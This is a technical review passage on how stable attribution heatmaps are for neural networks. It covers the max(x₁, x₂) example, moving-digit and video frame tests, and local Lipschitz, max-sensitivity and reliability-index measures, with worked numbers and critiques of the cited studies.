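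The violation also occurs outside toy examples. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found two networks that compute the same function but arrange their ReLU operations differently and get different LRP scores. The paper proves that the rules in *AttnLRP* for products of two input-dependent quantities have the same defect, and confirms it by experiment in linear attention layers, a simplified form of the layers that let a transformer relate words to each other. To see how a rule for products can go wrong, suppose it splits relevance equally between the two factors. If a network computes xyz as x times (yz), x gets half and y and z get a quarter each. If it computes (xy) times z, z gets half and x and y get a quarter each.

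Engineers can reduce the problem by agreeing on a standard form for networks. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, 2023) describes canonization, which restructures a network without changing its function to remove components that interfere with explanation methods. One such component is batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations during training and causes difficulties for many propagation rules. Canonization is simple for plain architectures and harder for densely connected ones. It would not settle the choice between the two ReLU networks for max(x₁, x₂), since neither contains a component to remove.

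### Whether the jump is a mistake

The jump in the sensitivity analysis scores is correct if the question is which small change would alter the output. At (1.01, 1.00), raising x₁ by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005, and raising x₂ by 0.005 does nothing. At (1.00, 1.01), the same increase in x₂ raises the output, and in x₁ does nothing. Anyone who read the deep Taylor scores of 0.51 and 0.50 as a guide to small changes would expect the two inputs to matter about equally, and would be wrong at both points. A continuous explanation cannot show the effects of small changes correctly on both sides of the diagonal, because those effects are discontinuous there.

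The reply is that attribution is meant to measure something different, namely how much each feature contributed to the output of 1.01. For that purpose, it seems odd to give x₂ no credit at (1.01, 1.00) and all of it at (1.00, 1.01). Either feature alone would give an output of at least 1.00, and each value changes by only 0.01 between the two points.

The reply is stronger against gradient × input and Integrated Gradients than against sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis is not meant to divide up the prediction, so the defence covers it fully. The other two methods are meant to do so, with scores that sum to 1.01, so they need a further argument. A defender could argue that one input really does set the maximum, however close the others are. At an auction, the highest bidder pays and the runner-up pays nothing, even if their bids were close, and nobody thinks this is an instability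 that needs fixing.

Whether a network works like an auction depends on how it computes the maximum. A max-pooling layer does, because it selects one input and discards the other. In the 2017 network, neuron a₃ supplies 1.005 of the 1.01 and draws on both inputs almost equally, while the neuron that detects the larger input supplies only 0.005. An explanation that satisfies implementation invariance cannot reflect this difference. People who want an explanation to describe the computation may therefore accept different scores for different networks, while people who want it to describe the function have to choose between the two questions on other grounds.

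The defence of the gradient also holds only for changes smaller than the gap between the inputs. At (1.01, 1.00), raising x₂ by 0.05 raises the output by 0.04, although the sensitivity score of x₂ is zero. Near a border, the changes for which the defence holds can be smaller than the noise in a camera sensor, and a deep network may have borders close by in many directions. A user who cares about changes of a realistic size needs something like an average of the gradient over such changes. SmoothGrad computes this kind of average, which turns the jump on this function into a gradual transition.

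## Tests on moving images and video frames

Montavon and colleagues test how much the jumps matter in a trained image classifier, since the function max(x₁, x₂) has only two inputs and cannot show this. They slide a handwritten "2" from left to right across the field of view of a convolutional network and track how the heatmaps change.

### The moving digit

The network is a digit classifier trained on MNIST. At each position of the digit, Montavon and colleagues record the network's score for the class "2" and compute three heatmaps, using sensitivity analysis, gradient × input and deep Taylor decomposition. They then pool each heatmap by adding up the attribution scores in each quadrant of the image. This gives four curves per method, which they plot against the digit's position alongside the network's score for "2".

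The prediction varies relatively little as the digit moves, but the quadrant scores of sensitivity analysis and gradient × input vary strongly. Only deep Taylor gives what the paper calls "reasonably continuous" explanations. The paper gives curves and a verbal description for one digit and one network, without a summary number. The result confirms that the methods also differ outside the two-input example, but it doesn't establish how large the difference usually is.

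A public notebook repeats the experiment with a network that classifies 99.35 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly. The digit moves one pixel at a time through 41 positions, from 20 pixels left of its original place to 20 pixels right. At either end most of the digit lies outside the 28 × 28 frame, so only the middle of the range gives pairs with nearly equal predictions. The notebook's sensitivity curves exaggerate the jumps because the code squares the gradient twice. When a derivative doubles, its score rises by a factor of 16 instead of 4.

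In this test, even a perfect method would produce curves that change as the digit moves. When the digit is on the left, the left quadrants should hold the relevance, and as the digit moves right, the relevance should shift gradually to the right quadrants. If the digit is 15 pixels wide and its relevance is spread evenly over that width, each one-pixel step across the middle of the image shifts about a fifteenth of the total. A curve that jumps up and down between steps indicates a discontinuous method.

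Part of deep Taylor's advantage on this test comes from limits on the size of its scores. They are never negative and, under the method's assumptions, sum to the prediction. Each curve therefore stays between zero and the prediction, and when the prediction is flat, a rise in one quadrant requires an equal total fall in the others. Gradient × input scores also sum to the prediction in a network without biases, but they can be negative, so one quadrant could rise to 10 while another falls to −9 and the total stays at 1. For sensitivity analysis, the four curves sum to the squared length of the gradient, which can change a lot even if the prediction does not.

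Pooling scores by quadrant makes the test easier to pass. A quadrant of an MNIST image has 196 pixels, so summing their scores shrinks independent jitter by a factor of 14 relative to the quadrant's total. Jumps that remain after summing must involve many pixels at once, which makes the poor result of the two gradient methods more convincing. But a method could completely rearrange its scores within a quadrant at every step without changing the curves.

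The test also requires scores that can meaningfully be added. Montavon and colleagues consider pooling valid for the three methods they compare, but not for deconvolution or guided backpropagation, two older methods that map a class back onto the image without dividing up a quantity. Testing those two methods on moving digits would require another way to compare heatmaps.

### Why a correct map has to change

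Without pooling, simply subtracting one heatmap from the next, pixel by pixel, fails badly for moving objects. For example, take a 28 × 28 image that is black except for a white vertical stroke, 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. Suppose that the model recognises the stroke wherever it is, with a prediction of 1, and that a perfect heatmap gives each of the stroke's 40 pixels a score of 1/40.

If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, twenty pixels turn black and lose their scores, and twenty others turn white and gain them, so the scores change by a total of 1. If it moves two pixels, the old and new strokes no longer overlap and the total change is 2, the largest possible for two non-negative maps that each sum to 1. By this measure the perfect heatmap has changed completely, although the stroke has only moved by its own width.

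The distance between the images is just as misleading. Moving the stroke by one pixel changes 40 pixel values by 1 each, so the L2 distance is √40 ≈ 6.3. Erasing the stroke also changes 40 values by 1 each, so the distance is the same. Under the 2017 formula, the shifted stroke is therefore no closer to the original than an empty picture is, and the ratio for the perfect map is only 1 / 6.3 ≈ 0.16. The moving-digit test uses a looser idea of "nearly equivalent", based on what a person sees, and its results do not translate into the formula's Lipschitz constants.

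Pooling fixes the numerator as long as the object stays inside one region. While the stroke is in the left half of the image, the two halves score (1, 0) at every step. When it crosses the middle, the scores change to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 1), in two steps. A thin object crossing a border produces a steep curve even under a perfect method, so the regions should be large compared with the movement, preferably with borders outside the object's path.

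A region can also move with the object. Montavon and colleagues describe earlier work by Lapuschkin and co-authors, who summed relevance separately inside the box around the object and over the rest of the image to measure how far a model relies on context. If computed on successive frames, these two sums would stay constant for the perfect heatmap of the stroke, wherever the stroke moved. They would change if a method's relevance jumped from the object to the background.

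### Undoing the motion

Motion compensation keeps the individual pixels and corrects for the movement. A program estimates the optical flow, which gives for each pixel in one frame the place where its content appears in the next. It then moves the scores of the first heatmap along the flow before subtracting:

‖R(xₜ₊₁) − WₜR(xₜ)‖₁

Here xₜ and xₜ₊₁ are neighbouring frames and Wₜ is the operation that moves the scores. For the stroke, the difference is zero if the flow is exact, but an error of one pixel brings back the full change of 1, so fine-grained heatmaps need very accurate flow. Flow is also undefined for anything that comes into view between frames, since it has no earlier position.

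*Visually Explaining 3D CNN Predictions for Video Classification* (Uchiyama, 2023) uses optical flow to build explanations instead of testing them. It applies occlusion to video, adapting the shape of the covered volume to the flow so that the mask follows a moving object through the clip. A mask fixed in place for several frames would cover a moving ball in the first frame and empty grass in the last.

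Covering many volumes one after another is slow, so Uchiyama also proposes an approximation from first derivatives. If covering a pixel means setting it to zero, a first-order estimate of the effect is gradient × input, the derivative times the pixel value, summed over the moving region being covered. The estimate therefore loses the continuity of exact occlusion. An adaptive mask adds a second source of change, since a small error in the flow can move the mask.

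Averaging over shifts is another way to correct for movement. Montavon and colleagues recommend it for removing ugly artefacts from LRP heatmaps, which can come from noisy filters in the first layer or from a large stride, meaning that the layer looks at the image only every few pixels. They shift the input by a few pixels in every possible way, compute a heatmap for each version, shift each heatmap back and take the average:

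R*(x) = (1/|T|) Σ τ⁻¹(R(τ(x))), summed over the shifts τ in T

Averaging also limits how much the heatmap can change when the object moves. With shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, there are 7 × 7 = 49 versions. When the object moves one pixel to the right, 42 of those versions are the same as before and 7 are new. If the absolute scores of each heatmap sum to 1, the averaged heatmap, once moved back into place, can change by at most 14/49 ≈ 0.29, against a maximum of 2 for a single heatmap. This bound holds for any attribution method as long as the object stays inside the frame, but it requires computing 49 heatmaps instead of one.

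### Equivariance

When an object moves in an image, its attribution scores should move with it. This property is called equivariance, and it can be written as R(τx) = τR(x), where R(x) is the heatmap for input x and τ is a shift or any other rearrangement of the pixels, such as a quarter turn. One measure of the error is ‖R(τx) − τR(x)‖₁ / ‖R(x)‖₁, which is zero when the scores move exactly as the pixels do. Because the transformation is known, this test doesn't require estimating optical flow.

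It is fair to demand equivariance only if the model treats the two images alike. Suppose that shifting any image leaves the prediction unchanged. Brightening a pixel and then shifting the image gives the same result as shifting first and then brightening the pixel in its new place. Brightening the pixel therefore has the same effect on the prediction before and after the shift, so the derivatives at the two positions are equal. The gradient of a shift-invariant model is thus exactly equivariant, and so are sensitivity analysis and gradient × input.

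This is surprising because the scores from these methods jump between similar inputs. The max function shows how a method can be both equivariant and discontinuous. The inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) from the previous section differ by a swap, which leaves the maximum unchanged. The sensitivity scores also swap, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the equivariance error is zero even though the continuity ratio is 141.

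A method can also be continuous without being equivariant. In the network that computes the same function with only two hidden neurons, the z⁺ rule gives (0.01, 1.00) and then (0, 1.01). The scores barely change, and the continuity ratio is 1.41. An equivariant method would give (1.00, 0.01) at the second point, so the error is 2.00 / 1.01 ≈ 1.98, close to the maximum of 2. A good result on one property is therefore not evidence for the other.

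The guarantee for gradients is weaker in real convolutional networks, because they are only approximately invariant to shifts. Strides and pooling layers sample the image on a grid, so shifting it by one pixel changes which values they sample. Padding treats the edges of the image differently from its centre, and fully connected layers can learn a separate weight for every position. An equivariance error on such a network therefore comes partly from the model, not only from the explanation method. Selecting only shifts that leave the prediction unchanged reduces the model's contribution but doesn't remove it, since two inputs can have equal predictions and different gradients.

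The test is different for changes of colour or brightness. These leave every object in place, so if the prediction stays the same, the heatmap should too. Gradient × input can fail this test even on a simple model. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂, which measures the contrast between two pixels and does not change if both become brighter by the same amount. At (0.6, 0.5) the scores are 0.6 and −0.5. Adding 0.3 to both pixels changes the scores to 0.9 and −0.8, although the prediction is still 0.1. Sensitivity analysis gives 1 and 1 in both cases. The gradient × input scores change smoothly with brightness, so a test for jumps would not detect this failure.

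Tests of semantic continuity change the meaning of an image gradually. For example, a drawing program could turn a circle into a square through a hundred intermediate shapes, each scored by a classifier that tells the two apart. The prediction has to change somewhere along the way, so the heatmap may change too, and the test checks whether they change together. Conservation requires the attribution scores to add up to the prediction, so their total change must be at least as large as the prediction's. A much larger change is suspicious where the prediction is nearly constant. Deciding how much is too much takes judgement, because the shape's outline also moves and a correct heatmap has to follow it.

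### Measuring heatmaps from frame to frame

Video provides similar inputs without anyone having to construct them. Successive frames usually look almost the same, the prediction seldom changes between them, and they are real images of the kind the model may receive in use. The barbell video of Samek and colleagues shows erratic gradients at the level of single pixels, but it is only one clip, and the more systematic measurements use coarser maps.

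*A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (Noh and Chan, 2026) applies three frame-to-frame measures to ultrasound videos of the heart. Let Hₜ be the normalised heatmap of frame t in a sequence of T frames.

- The consistency is the average Pearson correlation between consecutive heatmaps, C = (1/(T − 1)) Σ corr(Hₜ, Hₜ₊₁). A value of 1 means that the two have the same pattern.
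- The centroid motion is the average distance that the centre of the heatmap moves, M = (1/(T − 1)) Σ ‖cₜ₊₁ − cₜ‖₂. The centre cₜ is the average pixel position weighted by the scores, Σ (i, j)Hₜ(i, j) / Σ Hₜ(i, j).
- The temporal overlap compares the regions Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁ that contain the top 20 per cent of each heatmap's values. It divides the area they share by the area they cover together, |Sₜ ∩ Sₜ₊₁| / |Sₜ ∪ Sₜ₊₁|.

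None of the three compensates for motion. Applied to the perfect heatmap of the stroke, with the stroke itself as the top region, they give the following values:

| Heatmap | Correlation | Overlap | Centroid motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, stroke moves 1 pixel | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1 pixel |
| Perfect, stroke moves 2 pixels | −0.05 | 0 | 2 pixels |
| Frozen, whatever the stroke does | 1 | 1 | 0 |

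A correct heatmap scores lowest on correlation and overlap when it is fine-grained, and blurring it would raise both scores. Centroid motion is easier to interpret because its correct value is known to be the distance the object has moved, but it measures only the movement of the heatmap's centre. A heatmap that splits into two spots moving apart can have a centroid motion of zero.

Noh and Chan test networks that outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in videos from the collection EchoNet-Dynamic. One is a U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures, which works on single frames. The others are U-Nets with a memory module, called a ConvLSTM, that combines five frames. Noh and Chan train one such network for each of five frame spacings, from 1 to 10. All of them outline the ventricle about equally well. The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, applied to a late layer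 of each network, and the results are averages over 2,552 test samples:

| Frame spacing | Consistency, U-Net | Consistency, ConvLSTM | Centroid motion, U-Net | Centroid motion, ConvLSTM | Overlap, U-Net | Overlap, ConvLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.996 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.973 | 1.53 | 1.00 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| 6 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 1.89 | 1.65 | 0.990 | 0.734 |
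| 8 | 0.904 | 0.930 | 2.11 | 1.50 | 0.988 | 0.848 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 2.30 | 1.71 | 0.987 | 0.791 |

The U-Net columns come from a single network, so only the spacing between frames changes from row to row. The U-Net's consistency falls steadily as the spacing grows, which would happen with a beating heart even if the method were perfect. The value at a spacing of 1 is the most relevant to continuity, and it is high, at 0.991. This is partly because a late layer of an outlining network already contains something close to the outline, so the heatmap is about as steady as the output.

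At every spacing, the ConvLSTM network looks steadier than the U-Net by consistency and centroid motion but less steady by overlap. The measures may disagree because the ConvLSTM heatmaps are nearly flat inside the ventricle, so tiny changes could reorder the highest values and change the top region without changing the overall pattern.

Earlier layers give very different results. At a spacing of 1, Grad-CAM heatmaps from the end of the ConvLSTM network's encoder, which compresses each frame, have a consistency of 0.179 and a centroid motion of 19.9. Just after the memory module, the figures are 0.309 and 11.1. Noh and Chan stress that their measures cannot show whether these results come from an unstable explanation or from internal features that are supposed to change as the network takes in the sequence.

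The movement of the heart is unlikely to be the main cause of the variation in the encoder heatmaps, because the heatmaps are nearly unrelated even for adjacent frames. Their consistency is 0.179 at a spacing of 1 and between 0.087 and 0.123 at wider spacings, and the centroid moves by 20 to 23 at every spacing. If movement were the main cause, the heatmaps should agree much better at a spacing of 1 than at 10. A frame's place in the sequence could be the main cause, since the memory module may use the first frame quite differently from the fifth. Feeding the network five copies of the same frame could test this, because any remaining variation could not come from the video.

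### Frames and clips

The contrast between Noh and Chan's early and late layers may also come from how they collect the heatmaps. For the late layer, they run the network again for each frame, with a new window of five frames around it, so they are comparing explanations of different inputs. For the two earlier layers, they run it once and compare five heatmaps from that run, one for each input frame, which are all parts of one explanation.

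Only the first is a test of continuity. For a model that classifies a whole clip, the input is the clip, and a heatmap that changes smoothly from frame to frame within it is merely smooth along one of its axes. A suitable test for such a model slides the window. If x contains frames 1 to 16 of a video and x′ contains frames 2 to 17, they share 15 frames, and the scores of the shared frames can be compared directly:

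D = Σ ‖Rₜ(x) − Rₜ(x′)‖₁, summed over frames t = 2, …, 16

Here Rₜ is the part of the heatmap for frame t. This comparison needs no motion compensation because frame 7 is the same picture in both windows. With a conserving method, the scores must change somewhat, since the relevance of the frame that drops out has to go to other frames, but the change should be small for most clips.

Some methods seem likely to do badly on this test. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, study explanations of VideoMamba, a family of video classifiers that cut frames into patches and process them in sequence while updating an internal memory. The classifier reads the memory at the end of a pass that runs backward through the clip, immediately after the first frame, so that frame's contribution has had the least time to fade.

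Trędowicz and colleagues recorded which frame gets the most relevance in 300 clips of human actions from the Kinetics-400 collection, with 16 frames per clip. By chance, it would be the first frame in 6.2 per cent of clips. With Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, it is the first frame in 86.7 per cent, and with MambaLRP, a version of LRP for this type of network, in 67.0 per cent. The share is 14.7 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 28.0 per cent with their own method, READ, which traces the contents of the memory back to individual patches.

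These figures matter for continuity because frame 2 of one window is frame 1 of the next. A method that nearly always favours the first frame would move relevance from one picture to the next each time the window moved, even if the scene had not changed. Results on noise clips support the idea that a frame's position drives its score. On 40 clips of pure noise, MambaLRP's frame scores have a correlation of −0.72 with frame number for the model trained on Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips of people handling objects. The correlation is 0.07 for READ and 0.04 for a random heatmap.

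The preference for the first frame may not be a mistake. The model may rely more on that frame because of how it processes a clip, and an explanation that showed this would then be correct. Trędowicz and colleagues also measure how much the prediction rises when they restore the highest-scoring frames of a masked clip, and how much it falls when they remove those frames from the full clip. READ does better than MambaLRP on this test on Kinetics-400, by 0.144 to 0.139, with the same model size as above. MambaLRP does better on Something-Something v2, by 0.184 to 0.154, although it favours the first frame in 35.7 per cent of clips there and READ does so in only 6.7 per cent. A weaker preference for the first frame therefore does not by itself make an explanation more accurate.

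Clip-level heatmaps can also look steadier than they are because of how software scales them for display. Suppose the highest scores in four successive frames are 1, 1, 20 and 1. If the program divides all scores by the maximum of the clip, the four peaks become 0.05, 0.05, 1 and 0.05. Three frames now look almost blank, and a viewer could miss the hot spot moving from a tennis racket to the net between the first two. The scaling also makes the difference between those two heatmaps 20 times smaller. Dividing each frame by its own maximum makes the movement visible but hides the jump in size from 1 to 20. Pearson correlation hides that jump too, because multiplying a heatmap by 20 does not change the correlation. It is therefore safer to measure the raw scores first and to report the normalisation alongside any correlation.

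Other methods are smooth in time by construction. RISE covers random parts of the input and scores each part by its effect on the prediction. Trędowicz and colleagues include example heatmaps from a version that applies each mask to all frames at once, so it gives every frame the same relevance and cannot rank them. If every frame has the same heatmap, the consistency and overlap are both 1 and the centroid never moves. Methods that divide a clip into regions and track each one through time are similarly smooth, because a region keeps a single score for as long as it exists.

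### What a frozen heatmap scores

The frozen heatmap in the stroke example scores better than the perfect one on all three frame-to-frame measures, and this can also happen with real videos. If a camera on a tripod films a tennis match and a heatmap highlights the scoreboard in every frame, the heatmap's consistency and overlap are both 1 and its centroid does not move. Motion compensation does not reveal the problem, because the scoreboard's optical flow is zero. The share of relevance inside the box around the player would be close to zero, which would reveal the problem, but only if someone had already decided that the heatmap should highlight the player.

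Trędowicz and colleagues include as a control a constant heatmap, which highlights the centre of every frame regardless of the clip or the model. They measure how compact each method's heatmaps are by the fraction of the highest-scoring cells that touch another such cell. The control scores a perfect 1.00, while the best real method, READ, scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The control also often locates hands and objects, because people tend to film things in the middle of the picture. On 300 clips with boxes around hands and objects, its highest score falls inside a box in 70 per cent of frames, the same as for Integrated Gradients and more than Layer-CAM's 66 per cent.

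This control fails an equivariance test because the highlighted disc stays in the centre when the whole picture shifts. An edge detector would pass, since its highlights would move exactly with the image, marking the lettering on the scoreboard wherever it appeared. An edge detector could pass every test in this section, including the sliding-window comparison, because it treats each shared frame the same way in both windows.

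Consistency, overlap and centroid motion also don't detect a constant error in position. A heatmap that was always one patch off would get the same results as a correctly placed one, apart from effects at the edges of the frame. In VideoMamba, a convolution mixes each patch with the ones before it, which displaces the scores by 1.16 patches on average in the model that Trędowicz and colleagues examined. READ includes a correction for this displacement.

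Tests that involve the model can separate these cases. When Trędowicz and colleagues replace the model's weights with random ones, the centre control does not change (a correlation of 1.00), while the heatmaps of the four real methods have correlations of at most 0.06 with the originals. When they restore and remove the highest-scoring parts of clips from Something-Something v2, the control scores 0.10, against 0.22 to 0.47 for the real methods. Removal would also settle the scoreboard case. If covering the scoreboard lowers the score for "tennis", the model was using it, and a heatmap that stayed there throughout the match was correct.

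## Scores from small perturbations of the input

Consecutive video frames provide similar inputs, but most data do not come as a sequence, so researchers usually create similar inputs themselves to score continuity on a trained model. A program changes an input slightly in many different ways, computes attribution scores for the original and every altered copy, and reports the largest or average change in the scores.

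### The standard measures

The 2017 formula looks for the worst pair of inputs anywhere. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, object that nobody should expect similar explanations for inputs that are far apart. Their local Lipschitz estimate fixes one input x and considers only inputs within a radius ε of it:

L̂(x) = max over x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

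The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the scores R(x).
2. Choose an x′ within the radius, compute R(x′) and record the ratio.
3. Use the ratios recorded so far to choose the next x′, and repeat until the budget of evaluations runs out.
4. Report the largest ratio.

For the third step, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios seen so far and uses it to choose which points to try next. They do not follow a gradient towards the neighbour with the largest ratio because many attribution methods cannot be differentiated from end to end. The search may miss that neighbour, so the result is a lower bound on the largest ratio.

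Small continuous changes make little sense for some data, such as tables of categories. For such data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare x with each other test example within ε of it, and take the largest ratio of the distance between explanations to the distance between inputs. This method doesn't require a search over perturbed inputs.

Max-sensitivity, which Yeh and co-authors proposed in 2019, drops the division by distance:

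max over x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r of ‖R(x) − R(x′)‖

Programs usually estimate it from random neighbours. Its value never decreases as the radius r grows, so two results are comparable only at the same radius. But it stays finite where the scores jump.

Agarwal and co-authors (2022) introduced three relative measures. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, summarise the reasons: the 2018 estimate assumes that the model behaves similarly on nearby inputs, and it ignores what happens inside the model. Relative input stability is

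max over x′ of ‖(R(x) − R(x′)) / R(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

The measure divides by R(x) and x feature by feature, so it compares percentage changes. The small constant ε_min keeps the denominator above zero. Relative representation stability replaces the inputs in the denominator with a hidden layer's activations, and relative output stability divides by the change in the logits.

| Measure | Divides the change in scores by | Neighbours it keeps |
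|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | distance between the inputs | all within the radius |
| Max-sensitivity | nothing | all within the radius |
| Relative input stability | relative change in the input | those with the same predicted class |
| Relative representation stability | relative change in hidden activations | those with the same predicted class |
| Relative output stability | change in the logits | those with the same predicted class |

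Only the relative measures check the prediction, and they require only that both inputs get the same class, which is a loose test of similar predictions. Relative output stability gives the most weight to pairs with nearly equal predictions, because their denominator is smallest. The result can be arbitrary when the predictions are exactly equal. For max(x₁, x₂), the inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01) both give 1.01, and the deep Taylor scores change by about 2.8 per cent. With a denominator of ε_min = 0.000001, the ratio is about 28,000, and a different ε_min could give almost any other number.

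### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME, SHAP (a program that estimates Shapley values), plain gradient maps, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, a version of LRP, and occlusion. They used a radius of 0.1 and allowed 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

Their first tests used random forests trained on standard tabular datasets. A random forest has no gradients, so they could test only LIME and SHAP. The number of test points per dataset is 200 in the text but 100 in a figure caption. On the Boston housing data, they found pairs of nearly identical examples with considerably different attributions. For COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records made up of categorical data, they used logistic regression and looked for neighbours among about 600 test examples.

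The image tests began with an MNIST digit and three copies with added Gaussian noise. The predicted probability barely changed, but the heatmaps changed considerably, and those from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically in some cases. The search for the worst neighbour of each of 100 digits then found large changes for every method, most notably for LIME, which scores whole patches of an image at once.

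The search was too slow to run on more than a few ImageNet photographs. A ResNet classified one of them as a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. The worst neighbour looked almost the same to a person and had a probability of 0.7307, but its gradient map was very different.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that most of the methods are not robust, and that LIME and other methods that perturb the input are less stable than gradient methods. They plot the results for whole datasets without a table of values, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The search budget does not explain the gap, because the search used only a fifth as many evaluations for LIME and SHAP as for the other methods, which made it less likely to find their instability. All the estimates of instability are probably too low, since a search with 200 evaluations can't change each of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels once.

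A more serious problem is that the estimate depends on the scale of the scores and the units of the input, as the 2017 measure does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola nevertheless describe the estimate as unitless and use it to compare methods.

### A perfect zero from a method that jumps

The local Lipschitz estimate can also rank a discontinuous method first. For the function max(x₁, x₂), attribution scores can jump only where x₁ = x₂. The nearest such point to the input (1.3, 1.0) is 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.21 away, so a search with radius 0.1 misses it. The gradient is (1, 0) everywhere within that radius, so the estimate for sensitivity analysis is 0, the best possible value. The estimate for deep Taylor is 1.14, although its scores change gradually with the input.

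The point (1.05, 1.0) is 0.035 from the border. Just across the border, the sensitivity scores switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of √2. The ratio of the change in scores to the change in input is therefore √2 / 0.035 ≈ 40.

| Method | Estimate at (1.3, 1.0) | Estimate at (1.05, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0 | 40 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 41.5 |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | 1.14 | 1.14 |

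The value of 40 requires a neighbour just across the border. Of the points within 0.1 of (1.05, 1.0), 28 per cent lie across it, but most of these are farther away and give lower ratios. With 10 random neighbours, the median estimate is about 22, and with 50 it is about 31.

Random sampling does much worse in high dimensions. Suppose that the two inputs are pixels in an MNIST image and that the model ignores the other 782. A random step of length 0.1 is spread over 784 directions, so it typically moves only 0.1/28 ≈ 0.0036 towards or away from the border, which is 0.035 away. The chance that it crosses the border is less than one in a billion billion. Random sampling would therefore report zero for sensitivity analysis at (1.05, 1.0), although the correct value is still 40.

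Averaging over a test set is also a problem because one input can change the mean greatly. Suppose a test set has 100 inputs with x₂ = 1 and x₁ larger by 0.005, 0.015, 0.025 and so on up to 0.995. For a gap of g, the correct estimate for sensitivity analysis is 2/g if a perturbation can reach the border and zero otherwise. Only 14 of the 100 inputs are close enough. The mean is 9.2, and the closest input contributes 43 per cent of it. If that input's gap shrinks from 0.005 to 0.0005, the mean rises to 45. The median is zero in both cases. Deep Taylor has a mean and a median of 1.14, so it scores better than sensitivity analysis on the mean but worse on the median.

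### Radius and distance

The choice of radius can reverse a ranking in the same way. At (1.05, 1.0), sensitivity analysis does better than deep Taylor at any radius below 0.035 and much worse at any radius above it. At (1.3, 1.0), the ranking reverses at a radius of 0.21. No radius is correct in general, but a defensible choice is the size of real disturbances, such as the noise in a camera sensor or the rounding in a blood test.

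The meaning of a radius also depends on the scale of the features. A step of 0.1 is tiny for a house price in dollars but large for a proportion. If the programmer does not rescale the columns of a table, the same radius covers a much larger share of the range in some columns than in others.

The way distance is measured matters as much as the limit placed on it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define the neighbourhood as a ball, in which the total L2 distance is at most 0.1, but search a box, in which each feature may change by up to 0.1, because this is easier. The difference is small in two dimensions. For an MNIST digit, the corners of the box are at an L2 distance of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8 from the centre, and for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, almost 39. Two papers that both report ε = 0.1 can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds in the largest L2 distance they allow.

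### Typical noise instead of the worst neighbour

A user may care more about ordinary noise than about the worst neighbour. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, therefore average. They define the drift Δ(x) as the expected distance between the scores of x and those of a randomly altered copy, and convert it to the Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI(x) = 1 / (1 + Δ(x))

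A value of 1 means the scores never change. One version of the index, ERI-S, adds Gaussian noise to the input. Others duplicate features, shift the data distribution, or compare successive training checkpoints or neighbouring time steps.

Because the index uses an average, a jump counts in proportion to how often the noise crosses the border. For max(x₁, x₂) with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on each input, the index for sensitivity analysis is 1.00 at (1.3, 1.0) and 0.75 at (1.05, 1.0), while for deep Taylor it is about 0.95 at both points. The index never becomes infinite, and random sampling estimates an average well, but the index still depends on the scale of the attribution scores. For example, Integrated Gradients has an index of 0.992 for a ResNet-18 network under noise on the image collection CIFAR-10, which could mean that the heatmaps are steady or only that the attribution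 scores are small.

Sengupta and colleagues also show that uninformative explanations can get a good index. An explainer that always returns the same attribution scores gets a perfect 1, but the features it picks out have no predictive value (an R² of about zero, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Gradient × input picks out features with an R² of 0.87, but its index over neighbouring time steps is only 0.21.

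Their comparison of standard explainers deserves less weight, because the results table gives one value for drift between model checkpoints as −0.29, and an average of distances cannot be negative. The top-ranked method, MCIR, has zero drift by construction. On three datasets (brain recordings, motion sensors and electricity demand), the same table reports drift under noise of 0.95, 0.76 and 0.98 for SHAP and between 0.99 and 1.00 for Integrated Gradients.

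### Methods that vary on a fixed input

LIME draws random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. This noise inflates any ratio of score difference to input distance when the distance is small. If two runs typically differ by 0.05, the noise alone contributes 0.5 to the ratio for a neighbour at a distance of 0.1, and 50 at a distance of 0.001. A search for the largest ratio can therefore find a large one just by choosing very close neighbours, even if LIME's average scores change smoothly with the input.

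Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no repeated runs on unchanged inputs, so some of LIME's poor result in their 2018 paper may come from its randomness. Programmers can remove this effect by fixing the random seed, so that each input gets the same scores every time. They can also average many runs, or report how much the scores vary on an unchanged input alongside how much they vary between neighbouring inputs.

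Conti and colleagues measure the variation on an unchanged input by itself. They run each method 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of every feature's score. For two features with distributions p and q, the separability is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

This is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For two bell curves whose centres are 0.02 apart, it is 0.81 if both have a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.27 if both have a standard deviation of 0.05. In the second case, a user should not trust the order of the two features. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number for which each of the top k features is separated from the next by at least a chosen threshold.

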